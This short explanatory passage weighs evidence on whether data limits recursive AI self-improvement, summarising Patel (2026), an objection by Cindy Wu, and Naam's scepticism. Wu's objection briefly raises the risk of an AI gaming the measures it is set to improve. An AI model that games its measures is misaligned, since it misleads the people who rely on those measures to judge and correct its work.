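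The evidence on whether data would be a bottleneck is mixed. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study he commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage when a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. This could point to a bottleneck, since AI systems can't simply think up new facts about the world. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and ways of generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work, so AI systems that could replace them could do it too.

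Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, argues that much of the difficulty is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can improve on without gaming them. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. But success on such measures may not carry over to work whose results are harder to check. Patel himself says that current models can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

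In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) remains sceptical of recursive self-improvement. AI companies hold much of the data that could settle the dispute, and Davidson has asked them to publish it.
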